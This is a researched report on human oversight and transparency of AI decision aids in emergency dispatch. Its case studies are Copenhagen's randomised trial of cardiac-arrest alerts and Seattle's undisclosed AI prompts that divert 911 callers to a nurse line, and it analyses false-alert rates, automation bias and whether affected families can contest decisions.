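# Transparency and Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decisions in Emergencies

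## Emergency decisions by algorithm and the time left to check them

Emergency services and hospitals use software to help decide who gets help first. Some programs flag a suspected cardiac arrest while the caller is still on the line. Others rank the patients in a waiting room, warn a ward that someone may have sepsis, or send earthquake alerts to phones across a region. Human oversight of these systems means a person watches them and can step in when their output is wrong. Transparency means the people who run them, and the people they affect, can find out what they do and why. Both take time, and there may be very little of it in an emergency.

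Carey (2026), in *Survey*, estimates that 42% of American 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating artificial intelligence (AI), based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure combines centers that run a tool on live calls with centers that are only considering one, so it measures interest better than use.

### One call, and where software enters it

In December 2012, a man in Denmark called 112, the emergency number, because his 80-year-old father-in-law was unresponsive. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) includes part of the exchange. The dispatcher in Copenhagen asked whether the patient was unconscious and unresponsive to pain. The caller answered that he was breathing but not reacting. The dispatcher told him to check whether the chest was moving, and he said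 it was. When the dispatcher asked whether it was moving properly, the caller replied, "I would think so."

Nobody on that call recognised a cardiac arrest. A physician-staffed unit was sent at the highest priority, but the dispatcher never got the caller to start chest compressions, and the crew could not resuscitate the patient. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau et al., 2021) notes that a layperson can mistake the gasps of a patient whose heart has stopped for ordinary breathing. That may have happened here, but it is unclear from the transcript. The paper also reports that the chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth for every minute without resuscitation.

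There was no software on the line in 2012, but Copenhagen later added some. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. A model turns the speech into text and, every second, recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far. When the probability passes a preset threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers may ignore the alert, but if they heed it, they have instructions to send an ambulance and a physician at once. In an example from Zicari and colleagues, a "yes" to the question about unconsciousness raises the probability, a mention of blue lips raises it again, and the two together set off the alert.

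In the 2012 call, the software would have come in somewhere after "not reacting", while the dispatcher was still asking questions. It is unclear whether the score would have crossed the threshold, because the caller also kept reporting that the man was breathing.

### The terms

An algorithmic decision is one that a fixed scoring rule or a trained model makes, ranks or prompts. This definition is deliberately wide and covers both the Copenhagen alert and a points table on paper. Many of these decisions are triage, which means sorting people by urgency when there is not enough help for everyone at once. Under-triage means ranking a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means ranking them as more urgent.

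Review time is the time between a system's output and the point when further delay does real harm. Its length depends on the emergency, however good the software or staff are. In Blomberg and colleagues' trial, dispatchers who saw an alert took about 20 seconds on average to recognise the cardiac arrest themselves. Even that delay does some harm, because harm begins as soon as the heart stops.

A human is in the loop when the system's output has no effect until a person approves it, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Copenhagen dispatcher is in the loop because an alert does not send an ambulance by itself. An override is a person's decision to act against the system's output, such as a dispatcher's decision to ignore an alert.

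An explanation is information for the operator or the person affected about why the system gave a particular output. Copenhagen's alert does not include one. Zicari and colleagues found no account of how the model reaches its predictions, and Bloomberg Businessweek had already reported in *The AI That Spots Heart Attacks* (2018) that it is hard to tell which combination of factors led to the alert in any single call.

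Assigning a person to oversee an algorithm does not guarantee effective oversight. The law firm DLA Piper warns of governance documents that keep a person "in the loop" while the workflow gives that person little time and little information. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a stricter test from Sterz and colleagues, with four conditions. An effective overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise the problem, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted, for instance) and be motivated to do the job properly. A dispatcher with 20 seconds and no explanation for an alert clearly has the means to intervene, but may not know enough to recognise a problem. Beyond the alert, they have only what they have heard on the line and the answers to one or two further questions.

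A checklist from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight as the risk to people rises. This advice is hard to apply in emergencies, when there is often the least time to oversee the gravest decisions.

### Before, during and afterwards

Faas and colleagues note that oversight can take place at design time, at run time or at inspection time. Transparency divides in much the same way, according to when the information arrives.

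Before an algorithm is used, oversight consists of published rules and tests that show what the system is for, what data it draws on and how often it was right in trials. No emergency call is waiting at this stage, so urgency does not justify skipping it, but agencies still do. Seattle's fire department analysed medical 911 calls with AI for more than two years without public disclosure, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). Copenhagen's researchers published a randomised trial, but the model belongs to the company that built it. Zicari and colleagues could not rebuild it for an independent test, though they did reproduce the trial's findings from an anonymised dataset. Outsiders can therefore check how often the model was right, but not how it works.

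During the decision, transparency consists of what the operator and the caller are told, and neither can take in much. A dispatcher in mid-conversation can absorb a symbol or a short phrase, and a caller kneeling beside a relative cannot use a notice about speech recognition. There are good reasons to tell callers, but mostly at another time.

Once a decision has taken effect, oversight depends on records, notice and appeal. Records allow after-the-fact review, which means checking decisions that have already taken effect. The Copenhagen trial stored the exact time of every alert, whether the dispatcher heeded or ignored it. Without such a log, nobody could later establish what was on the dispatcher's screen. Notice means telling people that software played a part in their case. Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. It depends on both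 records and notice, since a family that has never heard of the alert cannot ask why the dispatcher ignored it. Zicari and colleagues expect relatives to want to know that neither human nor machine made an error.

The value of an appeal depends on whether anyone can still undo the harm. A person quarantined by mistake can be released. If a patient has died, a successful complaint gives the family an answer and perhaps compensation, and it improves the next caller's chances.

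### Why most alerts for rare emergencies are false

Three measures describe how well an alert system performs. Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real emergencies. Vendors and newspapers tend to quote sensitivity and specificity. Even when both are excellent, the positive predictive value can be very low, so that most of the alerts seen by the person at the screen are false.

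If 100 of 10,000 emergency calls concern a cardiac arrest, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% will flag 90 of the arrests. It will also wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,900 calls, or 495. Only about 15% of the 585 alerts are therefore real. The share is this low because ordinary calls outnumber arrests 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate on them produces many more false alerts than real ones.

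Even perfect sensitivity would raise the share of true alerts only to about 17%. For half of the alerts to be true at the original sensitivity, the specificity would have to reach about 99.1%. The share depends just as much on how common arrests are among the calls. If 10% of the calls were arrests, the same model, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would be right in two alerts out of three. An accuracy figure from one setting is therefore a poor guide to how many false alerts staff will face in another.

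Real figures from Copenhagen follow the same pattern. Blomberg and colleagues counted 1,110 cardiac arrests among 169,049 calls, or 0.7%. The model had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%, and 17.8% of its alerts were true. An earlier Bloomberg Businessweek article on the same software reported a 93% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate. If 0.7% of calls are cardiac arrests, those rates mean about three false alerts for every true one.

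### Two ways for a reviewer to fail

A human check is the obvious remedy for false alerts. But the reviewer can go wrong in two opposite directions.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The dispatcher sees the alert, assumes that the software has detected something, and sends the ambulance. A dispatcher may also stop asking about the breathing because no alert has appeared. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025) includes among the European Data Protection Supervisor's myths the beliefs that automation leaves human judgment untouched and that human supervision stops a decision from being automated.

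Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after many false or useless ones. With Copenhagen's figures, a dispatcher who dismissed every alert unread would be right about four times in five. Dispatchers would unlearn this habit slowly, because each of the city's 65 or so dispatchers handles only 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year, according to Zicari and colleagues. The system's designers favoured sensitivity because they considered a missed arrest more harmful than a false alert, but they limited it so that too many false alerts would not undermine the system's credibility.

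Both habits save effort, and the same person can have both. The textbook answer is to check everything with equal care. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check a model's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. They often went through every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. Grading tests is very different from dispatching ambulances, but the time per item is similar.

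### When checking first is worth the delay

Whether a person should check an alert before anyone acts on it depends on what the check prevents and what is lost by doing it. The condition below is a simple model made for this report, not a result from the literature.

Let p be the chance that an alert is true. Suppose first that the service acts on every alert at once. True alerts then cause no avoidable harm, and each false one causes harm F, so the expected harm per alert is (1 − p) F.

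Now put a reviewer in front. The reviewer cancels a share r of the false alerts, and the rest still do harm F. The reviewer also wrongly cancels a share m of the true alerts, each of which costs M, the harm of not acting. The true alerts that survive the check come late, and each costs L, the harm of the delay. The expected harm per alert is now (1 − p)(1 − r) F + p [(1 − m) L + m M]. Review before action pays when this sum is smaller than (1 − p) F, that is, when

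(1 − p) r F > p [(1 − m) L + m M].

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents by stopping false alerts, and the right side is the harm the reviewer adds by delaying some true alerts and cancelling others.

An example with invented numbers illustrates it. Suppose one alert in five is true (p = 0.2), and the reviewer cancels 80% of the false alerts (r = 0.8) and 5% of the true ones (m = 0.05). Suppose also that the harm of delay is L = 5 and the harm of not acting is M = 100. That ratio is plausible, since if the chance of survival falls by a tenth each minute, a half-minute delay lowers it by about 5%. The right side is then 0.2 × (4.75 + 5) = 1.95.

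If a false alert does little harm, say F = 1, review prevents harm of 0.64 (the left side) and adds 1.95, so the service should act first. A somewhat better reviewer would not change that. One who needed no time would still add harm of 1.0 through wrong cancellations while preventing 0.64, and one who never made a mistake would prevent 0.8 but add 1.0 through delay. If a false alert does serious harm, say F = 10, review prevents 6.4 and still adds 1.95, so it is clearly worthwhile. The two sides are equal when F is about 3.

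Review can do net harm if the reviewer trusts the algorithm too much or is too tired. Automation bias lowers r, and alert fatigue raises m. In the case with F = 10, review does more harm than good if the reviewer cancels fewer than about 24% of the false alerts or, with r back at 0.8, more than about 28% of the true ones.

The model treats r, m and L as separate, but a longer review usually improves the judgment and lengthens the delay. It also adds up harms that fall on different people. An unnecessary ambulance may do the caller no harm but arrive late for someone else, so F is hard to estimate even when the action is as benign as sending help. Finally, the model compares review only with acting on every alert, although with these numbers, acting on every alert unchecked is worse than having no alerts once F exceeds 25.

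L varies more from one emergency to another than the other terms do, because it depends on how long the check takes compared with the review time. The times below are rough orders of magnitude, and individual cases can fall well outside them.

| Decision | Typical review time | What happens if action comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake alert | Seconds | The shaking arrives before the warning |
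| Suspected cardiac arrest on an emergency call | Tens of seconds at most | The chance of survival falls by about a tenth a minute |
| Camera alarm for a gun | Under a minute | A real attacker gains time |
| Ranking patients in an emergency department | Minutes | A patient gets worse in the queue |
| Sepsis warning on a ward | Hours | Treatment starts late |
| Quarantine order from phone-location data | Hours to a day | An infected person meets others |
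| Reassigning a scarce ventilator | Days | Another patient goes without |

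## Copenhagen: alerts for cardiac arrest during emergency calls

Copenhagen's dispatchers were missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests during emergency calls, so they could not tell those callers to start chest compressions. The city's emergency medical service tested whether software analysing the same calls could catch some of these cases, first on old recordings and then, from September 2018, in a randomised trial on live calls. The software found arrests that dispatchers had missed, but showing dispatchers its alerts made little difference to how many arrests they recognised.

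### From speech to alert

The Danish company Corti built the software, and Seattle later used the company's technology on its own emergency calls. One model transcribes the call, and a second scores the transcript for signs of a cardiac arrest. Corti trained the system on recordings from 2014, each labelled according to whether the patient had been in cardiac arrest, and nobody specified which words should count as signs.

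The alert gives no reason, and *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) points out that it also shows no level of confidence. A call that barely crosses the threshold therefore produces the same alert as a near-certain arrest.

An earlier version of the model also analysed background sound. According to Zicari and colleagues, passing buses and chairs scraping on the floor set off many false alerts, so the designers restricted the model to spoken words, even though some noises were good signs of an arrest. The model now depends on the caller's description, as the dispatcher does, so if the caller mistakes gasping for breathing, both get the same wrong information. The model also processes every call as Danish, so it matches English speech to Danish words. It often works anyway, but it fails on some of these calls, and nobody has explained why.

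Accounts differ slightly on what a dispatcher should do after an alert. In the trial paper, a dispatcher who acts on the alert sends an ambulance and a physician immediately. Zicari and colleagues report that dispatchers were to repeat the questions about consciousness and breathing. Repeating them is a sensible check, but it takes up some of the time the alert saves.

### The test on recorded calls

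*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the model on 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The model recognised 772 of the arrests, compared with 665 for the dispatchers. Its total included 117 that the dispatchers had missed, but it failed to recognise 10 that they had identified. The median time to recognition was 44 seconds for the model and 54 for the dispatchers.

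In the 117 calls, the caller was more often unable to reach the patient, and the dispatcher had less often asked about consciousness, than in calls where dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest. A bystander had also seen the collapse more often (61% against 49%). The researchers suspect that gasping explains this last difference, since it is common just after a witnessed collapse.

The researchers did not want the model to dispatch ambulances by itself, because almost four in five of its alerts were false. They proposed using it to flag calls so that the dispatcher would pay closer attention to breathing and consciousness. Recordings could not show whether a flag would have that effect, because the dispatchers in them had never seen one.

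### The randomised trial

The trial ran until the end of December 2019. The emergency service received 226,130 calls in that time, but the model processed only 169,049 of them. It was down for the other quarter of calls because the servers were too small for the load. Dispatchers could not tell when the model was down, since the screen looked the same as when it had not detected a suspected cardiac arrest.

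Blomberg and colleagues randomised 5,242 calls that the model had flagged. Dispatchers saw the alert in one group, while in the other the system suppressed it and recorded when it would have appeared. The researchers analysed 654 confirmed arrests after excluding false alerts and other cases, such as those in which someone had already started resuscitation.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%). The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant (P = .15). A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

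The alerts did not speed up recognition either. Dispatchers took an average of 1.71 minutes to recognise an arrest with the alert and 1.70 without it. They recognised it 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and 22 seconds after a suppressed alert would have appeared. They started resuscitation instructions in 65% of the arrests with alerts and 62% of those without, which was not a significant difference.

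The model's own accuracy held up well on live calls:

| | Dispatchers, 2014 recordings | Model, 2014 recordings | Dispatchers, live calls | Model, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.5% | 84.1% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 33.0% | 20.9% | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The Copenhagen model worked about as well as promised, which is unusual because many models do worse on new data. But dispatchers performed much the same with it as without it.

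### The price of obeying every alert

If the system had shown every alert and dispatchers had acted on each one, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They missed 22 of these with the alert on the screen and 32 while the system suppressed it. They would also have recognised the other arrests about 20 seconds sooner. If the chance of survival falls by about a tenth each minute, a 20-second delay reduces it by roughly 3%.

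Blomberg and colleagues also counted 4,283 false alerts among the randomised calls. In 2,764 of these, the service had sent a full cardiac-arrest response anyway, which suggests that many of the patients seemed very ill. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, the other 1,519 calls would have received a full response they did not need. That is about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised, or about three a day across the region. The total number of ambulances dispatched would have risen by 2.7%.

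Each life saved would require far more than 28 responses, because recognising an arrest is only the first step. Fewer than one in ten patients survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, and dispatchers gave resuscitation instructions in only about 70% of the arrests they recognised. Besides wasting a journey, a false alert can also cause harm. Zicari and colleagues note that around ten minutes of chest compressions can injure a healthy person, although someone whose heart is beating would probably react before then.

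These figures can go into the condition given earlier for worthwhile review. About 18% of alerts were true (p = 0.178). Dispatchers gave a lesser response to 35.5% of the false alerts (r = 0.355) and failed to recognise 7% of the arrests despite an alert on the screen (m = 0.07). If failing to act on an arrest does 100 units of harm, a 20-second delay does about 3.3. Review then prevents more harm than it adds only if an unnecessary full response does more than about 6 units of harm.

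That threshold is probably too high, because help usually comes even when the arrest is missed. In the 2012 call, the service sent a physician at the highest priority although nobody had recognised the arrest. If the ambulance halves the harm of a miss, the threshold falls to about 4. Most unnecessary responses probably still do less harm than that if another ambulance is free, so there is a reasonable case for sending the full response as soon as the alert appears and letting the dispatcher cancel it, at least when ambulances are not scarce.

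### Why the alerts changed so little

Part of the answer is that the alerts could add little, because dispatchers already recognised most of the arrests that the model flagged. Without seeing the alert, they recognised 90.5% of those arrests, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. The hardest calls were often hard for both dispatchers and the model, which produced no alert when it missed an arrest. At a sensitivity of 85%, it missed about 165 of the 1,110 arrests among the calls it processed.

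The researchers had planned for a gain of ten percentage points, the approximate gap between the model and the dispatchers in the 2019 study. Dispatchers in the control group recognised 90.5% of arrests, so a gain of that size was impossible even if dispatchers had followed every alert. This was partly foreseeable from the recordings, because dispatchers had already recognised 655 of the 772 arrests (85%) that the model caught in 2014. If the alerts had led dispatchers to recognise half of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, a trial of this size would have had only about a two-in-three chance of a significant result.

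Randomising only flagged calls was still reasonable, because calls without an alert would have been handled the same way in both groups, and including them would have diluted any effect.

Dispatchers still missed 22 of the 318 arrests with an alert in front of them, which limited room for improvement does not explain. At the control group's rate, they would have missed about 30, so the alerts helped them recognize perhaps 8 more arrests and, given the uncertainty, possibly none.

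Distrust after false alerts is the most obvious explanation for the rest, and it is plausible. But the usual picture of alert fatigue, in which staff face a constant stream of alarms, fits Copenhagen badly. The system showed 2,581 alerts to about 65 dispatchers over 16 months, which is roughly 40 each, or two or three a month. On average, about seven of each dispatcher's 40 alerts were real. That was enough for dispatchers to learn that most alerts were false, but hardly enough to wear them down. They also had few chances to see the model detect a cardiac arrest they had missed.

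Dispatchers had little training in using the system. The lead investigator presented it at four one-hour staff meetings, and most dispatchers had a chance to see an alert during a one-month pilot before the trial. Blomberg and colleagues concede that they should have done more. There is some evidence that training can improve recognition from a similar starting point. *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* cites work by Hardeland and colleagues in which education, simulations and feedback raised recognition from 89% to 95%. However, that training taught dispatchers to recognise cardiac arrest rather than to trust software, and it may be a better use of the money.

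The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups. If seeing alerts taught them to listen for certain signs, they would have done better on the control calls too, and the trial would have understated the benefit of the alerts. Dispatchers' recognition of model-flagged arrests did rise from 85% in 2014 to 90.5% in the trial's control group, but other things changed over those years, and the two studies selected their calls differently.

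Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, stresses that no empirical study has investigated why dispatchers passed over particular alerts. Amann and colleagues go further than the evidence when they write that dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts. The published results show that dispatchers recognised an arrest in 93% of the cases with a true alert, but not how often the alert contributed to that recognition.

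The trial also did little to test the opposite danger, that a dispatcher might take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient's heart is beating. Dispatchers had little reason to do so during the trial, because the system suppressed half of the eligible alerts and was down for a quarter of calls. If a service showed every alert and kept the servers running, the absence of an alert would be more informative, and dispatchers would be more tempted to rely on it.

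### Would an explanation have helped?

Amann and colleagues, who include two of the trial's researchers, compared the existing system with an imagined version that explains its alerts. They propose highlighting the words or phrases that most influenced the model. An additional algorithm such as LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simpler one around a single prediction, could identify these. A dispatcher might then notice that a remark they had dismissed early in the call had become important. They might also see that an alert was based on something irrelevant and dismiss the alert with more confidence.

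Amann and colleagues mainly argue that, without such information, a dispatcher who disagrees with an alert can obey or ignore it but cannot weigh the reasons behind it against their own, even though the dispatcher remains responsible for the decision. They conclude that a system like this drives decisions more than it supports them. They even suggest that patients might do better if dispatchers followed it in most cases and looked out only for glaring errors, which is close to what the calculation above implies. This would give the system a much larger role than the modest flag described in the 2019 study.

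There are good objections to adding explanations. LIME's approximation may misrepresent what the model did, and a plausible but wrong reason could be worse than none. Amann and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations failed to make people follow a model's predictions and made its mistakes harder to spot. Corti's model is proprietary, so better methods than LIME might need the company's cooperation. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* points out that detailed explanations conflict with the time limits of an emergency call, so whatever appears on the screen has to be simple.

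Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial knew of good evidence that the model performed well, but they still missed arrests that it had flagged. This is a problem for critics of explanation, who also argue that doctors use plenty of tools they do not understand and that proof of good performance is enough. However, users must trust a tool without explanations before a trial can show that it helps patients, and the only evidence these dispatchers had was the recorded-call study.

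Highlighting words would probably help in some calls, but the benefit is easy to overestimate because the dispatcher has already heard them. If the caller has said that the patient is unconscious with blue lips, highlighting this may remind the dispatcher. It adds nothing when the caller has wrongly said that the patient is breathing normally. A prompt to ask a missed question might be more useful, but the system does not provide one. Even that would help in a limited number of calls, since dispatchers had failed to ask about consciousness in only about one in eight of the 2014 calls in which only the model recognised the arrest.

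Amann and colleagues do not claim to have shown that explanations would work, and they oppose legally requiring them in every system. Testing whether they help would require comparing no alert, an alert alone and an alert with highlighted words on live calls. The test would need to include enough cardiac arrests to detect a gain of a few percentage points.

### Later studies and use

No one appears to have run that trial. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found only two randomised trials of AI in emergency dispatch. One was the Copenhagen trial, which they rated as raising "some concerns" about bias. The other, from Sweden, tested software for deciding which patient should get an ambulance first, not for detecting cardiac arrest. Their search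 excluded conference papers and preprints, so it could have missed a very recent trial.

The newer evidence on cardiac arrest comes from retrospective analysis of calls. In a Swedish study by Byrsell and colleagues, the model recognised 86% of arrests, in a median of 72 seconds compared with 94 for dispatchers. Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, add that it recognised 36% of arrests within the first minute, while dispatchers recognised 25%. These gains are useful if dispatchers act on the model's alerts, which did not happen in Copenhagen. Puticiu and colleagues cite the Copenhagen trial as further validation of real-time support, although it validated the model's accuracy without showing that the support worked.

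Copenhagen put the system into production in autumn 2020, after the trial had ended but before its results were published. Zicari and colleagues learned that it had no CE certification as a medical device, which would have marked it as conforming with European rules. Lee and colleagues summarise a later study of its errors, which found a positive predictive value of 17.1%, no better than in the trial. The arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers. In 2021 the European Resuscitation Council's guidelines advised dispatch centres to consider AI for recognising cardiac arrest.

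### What a family could find out

The researchers counted the dispatchers as the trial's participants and obtained their written consent. They did not involve callers or patients in designing the system, reasoning that the patients were clinically dead and the callers had no interest in what the dispatcher's screen looked like. That is a fair reason for leaving them out of the screen design, but whether a family should learn afterwards that software had assessed the call is a separate question.

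The records would allow a fairly precise answer to some of the family's questions. The service recorded the calls, and the trial database held the time of each alert, including suppressed ones. In 22 of the analysed arrests, the records would show that the alert was on the screen and that the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest. In another 32, the model flagged the call but the trial withheld the alert from the dispatcher. Those patients received the usual standard of care, and the results give little reason to think that many would have fared better with the alert, but their families might still want to know about it. The service could play them the call and show them the time of the alert, but could not explain why the model had flagged the call.

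## Seattle and New Orleans: AI in 911 call handling

Seattle also runs Corti's software on live emergency calls. In Copenhagen, the software's alerts identified callers who might need more help than the dispatcher realised, but Seattle's prompts identify callers who may need less and suggest transferring them to a nurse instead of sending an ambulance right away. New Orleans uses software from another company, Carbyne, to answer some 911 calls about car crashes with an automated voice and no human call-taker on the line.

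Neither city appears to have published anything like Copenhagen's randomised trial. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and the agencies' replies to them.

### How Seattle's prompts work

In 2019, the Seattle Fire Department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti that gave the company access to 911 calls to train its software. According to assistant chief Chris Lombard, the department at first used the AI only on completed calls, to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. This was a sensible use because staff can review only a small share of calls.

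That changed in December 2023, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) in The Seattle Times. The software now analyses every medical 911 call as it happens. When it rates a call as suitable for the nurse line, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher decides whether to transfer the caller or ignore the message, and Lombard said that the department does not penalise anyone for ignoring it.

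Fire chief Harold Scoggins later told the city council that the messages depend on the caller's words, pace and tone. If so, the Seattle software uses more of the call than the Copenhagen model, which its designers limited to spoken words. None of the published accounts mentions the software giving a reason with its messages.

The nurse line opened in 2022. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs it from Texas. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual consultation, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. When the department set up the line, it also changed AMR's contract so that ambulances ordered by nurses no longer had to arrive within the city's time limits. A caller who turns out to need an ambulance may wait for hours, and the city does not track how many callers wait that long.

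### A wrong prompt sends help away

A wrong prompt in Seattle causes under-triage, which can leave a seriously ill person waiting for a nurse to recognise the problem. A false alert in Copenhagen caused over-triage, which led at worst to an unnecessary ambulance and some needless chest compressions.

This makes a human check much easier to justify. A caller with a minor complaint is hardly harmed if the dispatcher asks a few more questions before transferring them. The check does harm mainly when the dispatcher rejects a correct prompt and sends an unneeded ambulance.

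Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of prompts are right, and that dispatchers reject half of the wrong ones and a fifth of the right ones. Checking then does more good than harm if wrongly diverting a caller is more than about eight times as harmful as sending an unnecessary ambulance. If dispatchers catch only one wrong prompt in ten, it must be more than 38 times as harmful. The harm may exceed even that ratio when the wrongly diverted caller could die.

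So the department is right to leave the decision with dispatchers. But they may not catch the wrong prompts, and none of the reporting covers how often they override a prompt.

### The rise in diversions

The only published result is a count of transfers. In a 2024 press release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. A department spokesperson told Beekman in May 2026 that the increase was actually 32%. With a 32% increase, about a quarter of the callers now sent to the nurse line would not have been sent there before, rather than the third implied by a 50% increase.

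Neither figure shows that the prompts are accurate. As far as the published descriptions indicate, the software suggests transfers but never warns dispatchers against them, so even random prompts would increase transfers if dispatchers sometimes followed them. The nurse line was also less than two years old when the prompts began, so its use might have grown without them.

The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* infers from a 32% increase in transfers that dispatchers follow the prompts more often than not, but the number of prompts is unknown, so the increase doesn't show this. If transfers rose from 100 to 132 over some period, the extra 32 could have come from 40 prompts or from 400.

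Sayre had hoped that the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at similar rates, but he said at a 2025 symposium that they had not. Over many calls, each dispatcher should get much the same mix of patients, so their rates should have converged if everyone had obeyed the prompts. The remaining differences are slightly better evidence about automation bias, and mildly reassuring, because they suggest that at least some dispatchers use their own judgment. But they also mean that the prompts have not achieved the consistency that was the department's stated reason for introducing them.

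Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. It is unclear what he meant by "validated". Lombard told Beekman that the department had no figures to share on whether the AI improved outcomes for callers. A useful evaluation would compare outcomes for callers transferred after a prompt with those for callers transferred without one, including how many needed an ambulance and how long it took. The city cannot do the last part without AMR's records.

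### The lawsuit over a 2022 call

Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 on 8 April 2022 with knee pain, and the dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and called 911 back several times. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she died without receiving care.

Some accounts link her death to the AI. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists "at least one wrongful death lawsuit" among the harms it attributes partly to the software. That summary, which was written by an AI, gets the order of events wrong, because Hogan called 20 months before the live prompts began. The Next Web and GeekWire both give the correct order, and GeekWire describes the case as a problem with the nurse line.

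The chronology relies partly on the department's account. Corti's chief executive has written that AI has given Seattle's dispatchers "real-time, data-driven support" since 2019, while Lombard says the department used no AI on live calls until the nurse-line prompts. Even if the company's account is right, nobody has produced evidence of a prompt in Hogan's call, and the nurse line was only about two months old.

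Her case still matters for judging the prompts, because the same loose rules on ambulance waits apply to everyone transferred today. It also shows how little a caller can do about a bad transfer. The obvious way to contest one is to call back, which Hogan tried. A rule could send any transferred caller who calls 911 again straight to a senior dispatcher. It would cost little and would work whether or not software had suggested the transfer.

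### The reviews that Seattle skipped

Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance covers this kind of technology. It requires council approval for technology that "observes, monitors, or collects data about individuals" in ways that raise concerns about civil liberties or social justice. The department never put the call prompts through that process, and it did not tell callers about them or mention them on its website.

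Why it skipped the review is unclear. According to The Next Web, a department spokesperson said Corti's software is not surveillance technology because it neither stores call audio nor identifies callers. The Next Web cites GeekWire for this, but GeekWire's article contains no such statement.

The department has followed the ordinance for other tools. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022) examined its older dispatch software for the City Auditor. That program recommends which vehicles to send, based on a typed description of the problem and an address. It is hard to see why it needs a surveillance review while a program that analyses the caller's speech does not, although the older program arguably raises a greater privacy concern because the department shares most of its data with other bodies.

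The contrast with drones is even sharper. According to Seattle Fire Department's *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire, medical and rescue responses* (2026), the department wanted up to three drones and would have used them 2,589 times in 2025. It published a draft impact report, with a summary in eight languages, and scheduled four public meetings for July and August 2026. The drones would not record video. The AI analysed every medical call among the 197,926 calls of all kinds that the department received in 2025.

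A review might also have addressed a warning the city already had. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo warned AI could introduce bias based on accent, disability and race. The warning went unaddressed before the live prompts began, and experts now want the city to suspend them until it completes a public evaluation. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI* adds that the memo came from a former chief privacy officer and recommended equity reviews and public communication. That article is partly machine-written, so these details need confirmation.

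The memo's concern about accents is plausible. In Copenhagen, the model failed on some calls in English, and its misses often involved language barriers. In Seattle, the software could misinterpret a caller's speech and give a wrong prompt while the dispatcher is also struggling to understand the caller. Dispatchers would then be least able to catch errors where the software is most likely to make them. This is a reason to test the prompts on calls from people with different accents, but it is not yet evidence that the prompts are biased.

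### A review of a different Corti product

The city published Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) on 31 August 2026. It covers a different Corti product, Corti Assistant, a note-taking app that paramedics are to try out for at least six months. The app transcribes their conversation with a patient. The paramedic corrects the transcript, a language model extracts the medical details, and the paramedic checks those before copying them into the patient's record. The paramedic's own notes remain the authoritative source throughout.

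Crews are supposed to tell patients about the transcription before it starts, and patients may refuse it. Callers to 911 are not told about the call prompts and cannot refuse them, although the prompts can affect whether an ambulance comes. This assessment is not a review of those prompts.

### The council's questions

By early September 2026, the council's public safety committee had questioned the department about the nurse line and the AI. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that Scoggins stressed that dispatchers control every transfer. Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed this as keeping humans in the loop.

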